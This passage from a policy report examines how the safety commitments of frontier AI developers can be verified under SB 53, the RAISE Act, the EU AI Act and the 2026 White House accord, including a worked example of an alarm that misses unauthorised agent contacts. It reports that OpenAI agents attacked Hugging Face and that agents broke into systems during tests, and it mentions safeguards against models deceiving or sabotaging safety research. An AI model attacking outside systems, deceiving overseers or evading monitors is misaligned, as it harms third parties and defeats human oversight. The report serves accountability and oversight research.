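The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards to stop models in that category from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place.

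OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement.

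The Midas Project reasonably replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so it was hard to be sure that the new one lacked the ability. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

These arguments leave the alleged violation unproven, but an investigator would know where to start. The framework contains a condition and a set of safeguards, and the company has stated why it thought the condition did not apply. The attorney general could ask for the indirect tests, the staff's reasoning and any earlier internal interpretation of the disputed sentence. By contrast, someone investigating the 2023 red-teaming pledge would first have had to decide what "significant attention" meant.

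The dispute also shows that if ambiguity is a good defence, letting companies write their own standard gives them an incentive to keep it vague. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. A company can also weaken its plan for future models if it publishes the change and a justification.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI was about a separate matter, the attack on Hugging Face. Other states have also pressed OpenAI about that attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15 states, but a public demand alone does not oblige a company to open its records.

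### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. A permanent office could build expertise and compare one company's reports with another's.

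Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could compare a company's published rules with records of what its staff did, which is not possible with model tests or incident reports. How much the audits prove will depend on which records auditors can see and how free they are to report bad news. The same concerns apply to the auditors in the 2026 accord.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove these state powers. In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and argued that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development. The proposal had not become law by July. A bipartisan draft that circulated in June would have temporarily overridden certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado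 law, but that law deals with discrimination by algorithms rather than the safety of frontier models.

If Congress adopted the White House's position in full, the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be especially vulnerable because they regulate developers directly. The proposal would let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws. California could still sue a company for misleading the public, but the company might no longer have to publish a safety framework, which gives investigators something specific to compare with its conduct.

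### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers of any agreement or law discussed here. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking. These duties overlap with the three 2023 pledges most relevant to dangerous models.

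The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above this threshold but was below the one in Biden's order. Meta declined to sign the European code of practice, which describes one way to comply with the act, but the act still applies to the company.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand the documents the act requires companies to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access to the model through a programming interface, or for access to the source code.

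A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

A company would have much less reason to treat a fine of that size as an ordinary cost than it would a $1 million penalty in California. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

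With these powers, an official could ask for the test plan behind a model, compare it with the results, and have experts repeat a doubtful test. But the company still produces the documents, and the act's provisions on general-purpose models do not expressly let officials visit its server rooms unannounced. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the act, although the 2023 security pledge was specifically about unreleased models. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

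The Commission would be checking compliance with European law, so a finding that a company had tested a model properly in 2026 would not show that it had done so in 2023. Confidentiality rules also limit what the public or the US government would learn from the evidence.

| Instrument | Standard | Access | Competence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK access agreements | No pass mark for the company's conduct | Models, if the company agrees | Specialist testers | None in law |
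| US access agreements | No pass mark for the company's conduct | Models, often with safeguards reduced, if the company agrees | CAISSI and experts from other agencies | Voluntary improvements |
| June 2026 executive order | Classified threshold for hacking ability | Covered models, if the company agrees | NSA and other agencies | None for declining |
| October 2026 incident practices | Defined incidents and near-misses | Reports, if the company chooses to send them | CAISSI and NSA | None for declining |
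| SB 53 | The company's own published framework and the law's reporting rules | Required reports, plus records in an investigation | Attorney general's office, with outside experts if needed | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published safety plans and a 72-hour reporting rule | Required reports, plus records in an investigation | New state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
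| EU AI Act | Legal duties, with a code of practice as a guide | Documents and models on demand | Commission staff and appointed experts | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |

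## Can auditors hired by the companies do the checking?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have outsiders assess whether their safety controls work. The 2023 pledges contained no such promise, so this is a step toward verification. But each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no minimum for what the auditor has to see.

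### What the companies signed

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
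2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

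The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously committed to them.

All the signatories except xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had made the 2023 pledges, so eleven of the sixteen companies that made them are outside the accord. Those eleven include Microsoft and Amazon, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

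### The deadlines set on 3 December

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises the White House's statement on the meeting. The companies agreed to do the following:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
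|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

As of 4 December 2026, neither date had passed, so no company could yet have missed one.

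These deadlines are much easier to check than the 2023 promise to act "immediately", because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by December 31. But outsiders will know only if the company tells them. In the White House's statement, the companies agreed to announce only the process for internal controls.

The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. If the contract fixes what the auditor will examine, the company will choose the scope of the audit before it has decided what good controls look like. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have only 31 days before the board committee is due to meet, while even an ordinary SOC 2 Type 2 audit often covers at least six months. The committee's first review will therefore probably rest mostly on what the company's own staff report.

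*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, pointed out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. It also reported that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia and xAI were not on the Forum's list of members in June, so they may need to join or make other arrangements.

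Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. When Trump announced it in October, he said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An official with that job who also has to check companies' controls may be reluctant to publicise bad news about an American developer.

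### How the accord compares with the 2023 pledges

| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Eight broad promises without a test for compliance | "Robust" controls that operate "as intended", with minimum standards due from the companies |
| Access | No outsider has a right to the evidence | An auditor of the company's choice, with no minimum access |
| Competence | Nobody has the job of checking | An internal team and an outside auditor, with no required qualifications |
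| Consequence | None in the text | None in the text |

The weakest part of the accord is its standard, because an auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" is comparing them with the company's own intentions. A company that intends to review 1% of its agents' activity and does so would pass, while one that tries to review all of it and manages 90% would fail, despite watching its models much more closely. The companies' joint meetings may eventually produce a common standard, but for now the accord does not specify a single testing method or a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

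The accord's controls have to cover models "during training and deployment", a broader scope than that of the 2023 red-teaming pledge, which covered major public releases. Several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests and internal work, so a serious auditor would now have a reason to examine both.

But the accord omits much of what the companies promised in 2023. It does not mention protecting model weights, watermarking or publishing reports on what models can do, and it does not commit companies to tell governments about dangers. A company could get an excellent report from its auditor and still let hundreds of people copy its best model. The audit also would not cover how the company tested its models in 2023.

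Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that agencies such as the FTC could still punish companies for breaking their commitments, because the companies made them publicly. The FTC would face most of the same problems as with the 2023 pledges, including how to define "robust", but it could more easily disprove a false claim to have hired an independent auditor.

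Others want heavier penalties. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that reducing the harm from AI requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers. Even if he is right, a court needs evidence of what a company did to decide whether it is liable, and a good audit could supply some of that evidence.

### Two audits that would both count

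The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, called this a critical gap and warned that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. Her criticism is correct, although her firm, Schellman, sells this kind of audit and would probably gain from stricter rules on who can do the work.

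Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have an alarm that should go off whenever an AI agent contacts an outside computer system without permission. Neither company knows that its alarm misses one in ten of these contacts.

Alder hires two auditors for two weeks. They read the monitoring policy, interview the head of the internal team and review the records of 40 alarms chosen by Alder's staff. Staff handled all 40 properly, and the auditors report no sign of a failing control. They are honest and competent, but they could not have found the fault, because a contact that the alarm misses leaves no alarm record.

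Birch gives six auditors four months, with full access to its logs, test systems and staff. They have agents attempt 100 unauthorised contacts and count the alarms. On average 10 attempts will go unnoticed, and the probability that the alarm catches all 100 is only

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003%.

They also search the raw network logs from earlier months for contacts the alarm missed, and read the release records to see whether an alarm has ever delayed a model.

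Both companies could then announce that an independent auditor had assessed their controls. Alder's report would be clean, and Birch's would list faults. A customer who saw only a short summary of each might well choose Alder.

One could object that Alder did not really keep its promise, because reading a policy shows how a control should operate, not how it actually operates. Alder would answer that its auditors also looked at 40 real alarms. The accord does not specify a sample size, number of days or list of records that would settle the argument.

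### Why independence on paper isn't enough

Alder got its clean report through four ordinary decisions that the accord leaves to the company, and it did not need to bribe or deceive anybody.

The audited company chose its auditor. Even an auditor with no shares in the company and no relatives on its staff may still want the contract next year. The accord has six signatories, so an auditor that angers one of them risks losing about a sixth of its possible customers, at least until Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028. Desai also raised the problem that a firm auditing controls it helped design would be judging its own work.

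Alder also set the scope of the audit. A company could ask its auditor to examine the chatbot it sells and leave out the agents its researchers use. The auditor's report might be accurate about everything it covers, but readers could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole company.

Access matters just as much, because auditors can judge only the records they see. In Alder's case, staff picked the 40 alarms. An auditor who could draw a random sample from the server would know that nobody had removed the embarrassing ones, but the sample still wouldn't reveal the missed contacts.

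Finally, the report goes to a committee of the company's own board. The accord does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the government. The committee is supposed to be independent, but the accord does not define independence for directors either. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board.

There is good experimental evidence that these arrangements matter. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). One group of factories kept choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated.

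Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Its results may also not apply to well-known firms with reputations to lose. However, a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch, because a second team could measure the same chimney again and find a false reading, but nobody can do the same with a verdict that a company's controls are "robust".

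Company-paid audits can work reasonably well under strict rules. Listed American companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law limits what else those firms can sell them, and a public board inspects the auditors' work. A committee of independent directors, not management, must appoint the auditor. Congress tightened these rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The accord includes a board committee but does not let it choose the auditor, and has no equivalent of the other rules.

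The Cato Institute argues that letting companies pick their own auditors, who would need no government licence, is flexible and avoids the usual faults of licensing. It also expects audits to help courts decide, after something goes wrong, whether a company was reckless or had a true accident. That is a good argument for audits like Birch's. But after a serious break-in, Alder could also show the court a clean report, which would make it look more careful than it was.

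### Four levels of assurance

The leading proposal for more rigorous audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and many co-authors. Auditors would use non-public information to check companies' claims about safety and security. They would examine the company as well as its models, including how it protects its weights, uses models internally and decides whether a model is safe to release.

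The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust. In outline:

1. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. They test it and see some non-public information, but still rely heavily on the company's account. This is roughly the best of current practice.
2. At level 2, they also examine the organisation, using internal documents and interviews with staff, and they have longer to do it.
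3. At level 3, they have deep enough access over a long enough period to confirm the most important claims from underlying records.
4. At level 4, they check continuously, with methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Governments could rely on this kind of evidence in a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think the highest levels need more technical work. On their scale, Alder's audit would probably not reach level 1, because its auditors barely tested the system, while Birch's would be at about level 2. If the accord had required every company to publish the level of its audit, customers would have learned much more from the two announcements.

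Levels of assurance help with auditors' access and competence, but much less with deciding what counts as safe enough. Birch's auditors could establish that the alarm misses one contact in ten, but someone would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. They also suggest standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for an easy audit, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company.

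Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce but probably the least effective. In Gujarat, everyone already knew that the factories paid the auditors. A common fund that assigned and paid auditors would be closer to what worked there. The six signatories could set one up without a new law, though they would have to give up choosing their own auditors.

Brundage founded a non-profit that promotes this kind of auditing, so he has an interest in the idea succeeding. The organisation does not do audits itself, which makes his position less awkward than Desai's.

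### The outsiders OpenAI and Anthropic let in

OpenAI and Anthropic had made their own arrangements with outside evaluators before they signed the accord. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR examine records of what the agents had done. METR had no legal power to demand records, so OpenAI controlled what METR could see. On 26 August METR published its findings under its own name, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI released its own report the same day, so readers could compare the two.

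On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies would grant this access voluntarily, and no US law entitles the evaluators to stay if a company withdraws it. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could find problems that Alder's visitors would miss. The contracts will determine whether the public or the government hears about those problems, and the most important term is whether the evaluators can publish without the company's permission.

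### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Audits like Birch's are expensive. Even at a generous $1 million a year for each auditor, however, six people for four months would cost

6 × $1 million × 4/12 = $2 million.

OpenAI's search for past incidents would cost more than $500,000 a day, so it would match the auditors' fee in about four days. The company's staff would also have to spend time helping the auditors, and a release might have to wait for them. Together, the staff time and the delay could easily cost more than the fee.

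The objection is much stronger for small developers. Desai acknowledged that an audit too expensive for them would leave gaps in the market, and she wants requirements to match the risks. A company that makes a weak model for sorting invoices doesn't need six auditors for four months.

Companies also have good reason to worry about leaks. Every auditor with access to the weights is one more person who could steal them, and an auditor's notes on weak defences would be useful to an attacker. But auditors rarely need a copy of the weights. They can work on the company's premises and computers, leave their notes there, and run tests through a system that limits what comes out. They can then publish the audit's scope, level and main conclusions without revealing how the defences work. The public would then rely on the auditor's word instead of the company's, which is an improvement only if the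 auditor is independent in practice.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She argues that an audit needs both kinds of expertise because neither is enough to assess a whole AI system. Few firms have both kinds of staff, and six of the world's largest technology companies are due to hire auditors by the same date.

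The small number of specialists makes conflicts of interest more likely. Irregular, for example, was involved in the test incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and knows a great deal about how such tests fail. But if one of these companies hired Irregular to audit its testing controls, Irregular could end up assessing its own work. Requiring former AI company employees to wait before becoming auditors would make auditors more independent but would shrink the pool further.

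Mixed teams would partly solve the problem, and the audit industry has started to move in that direction. Desai describes a joint service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of agents. The government could also lend experts from its own testing centre, though that would take them away from testing new models.

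None of this will produce six audits like Birch's by early 2027. As a more realistic first step, each company could name its auditor, publish the scope of the work and commit to a date for the report. Outsiders could then at least see which companies had hired an Alder-style reviewer and ask them why.
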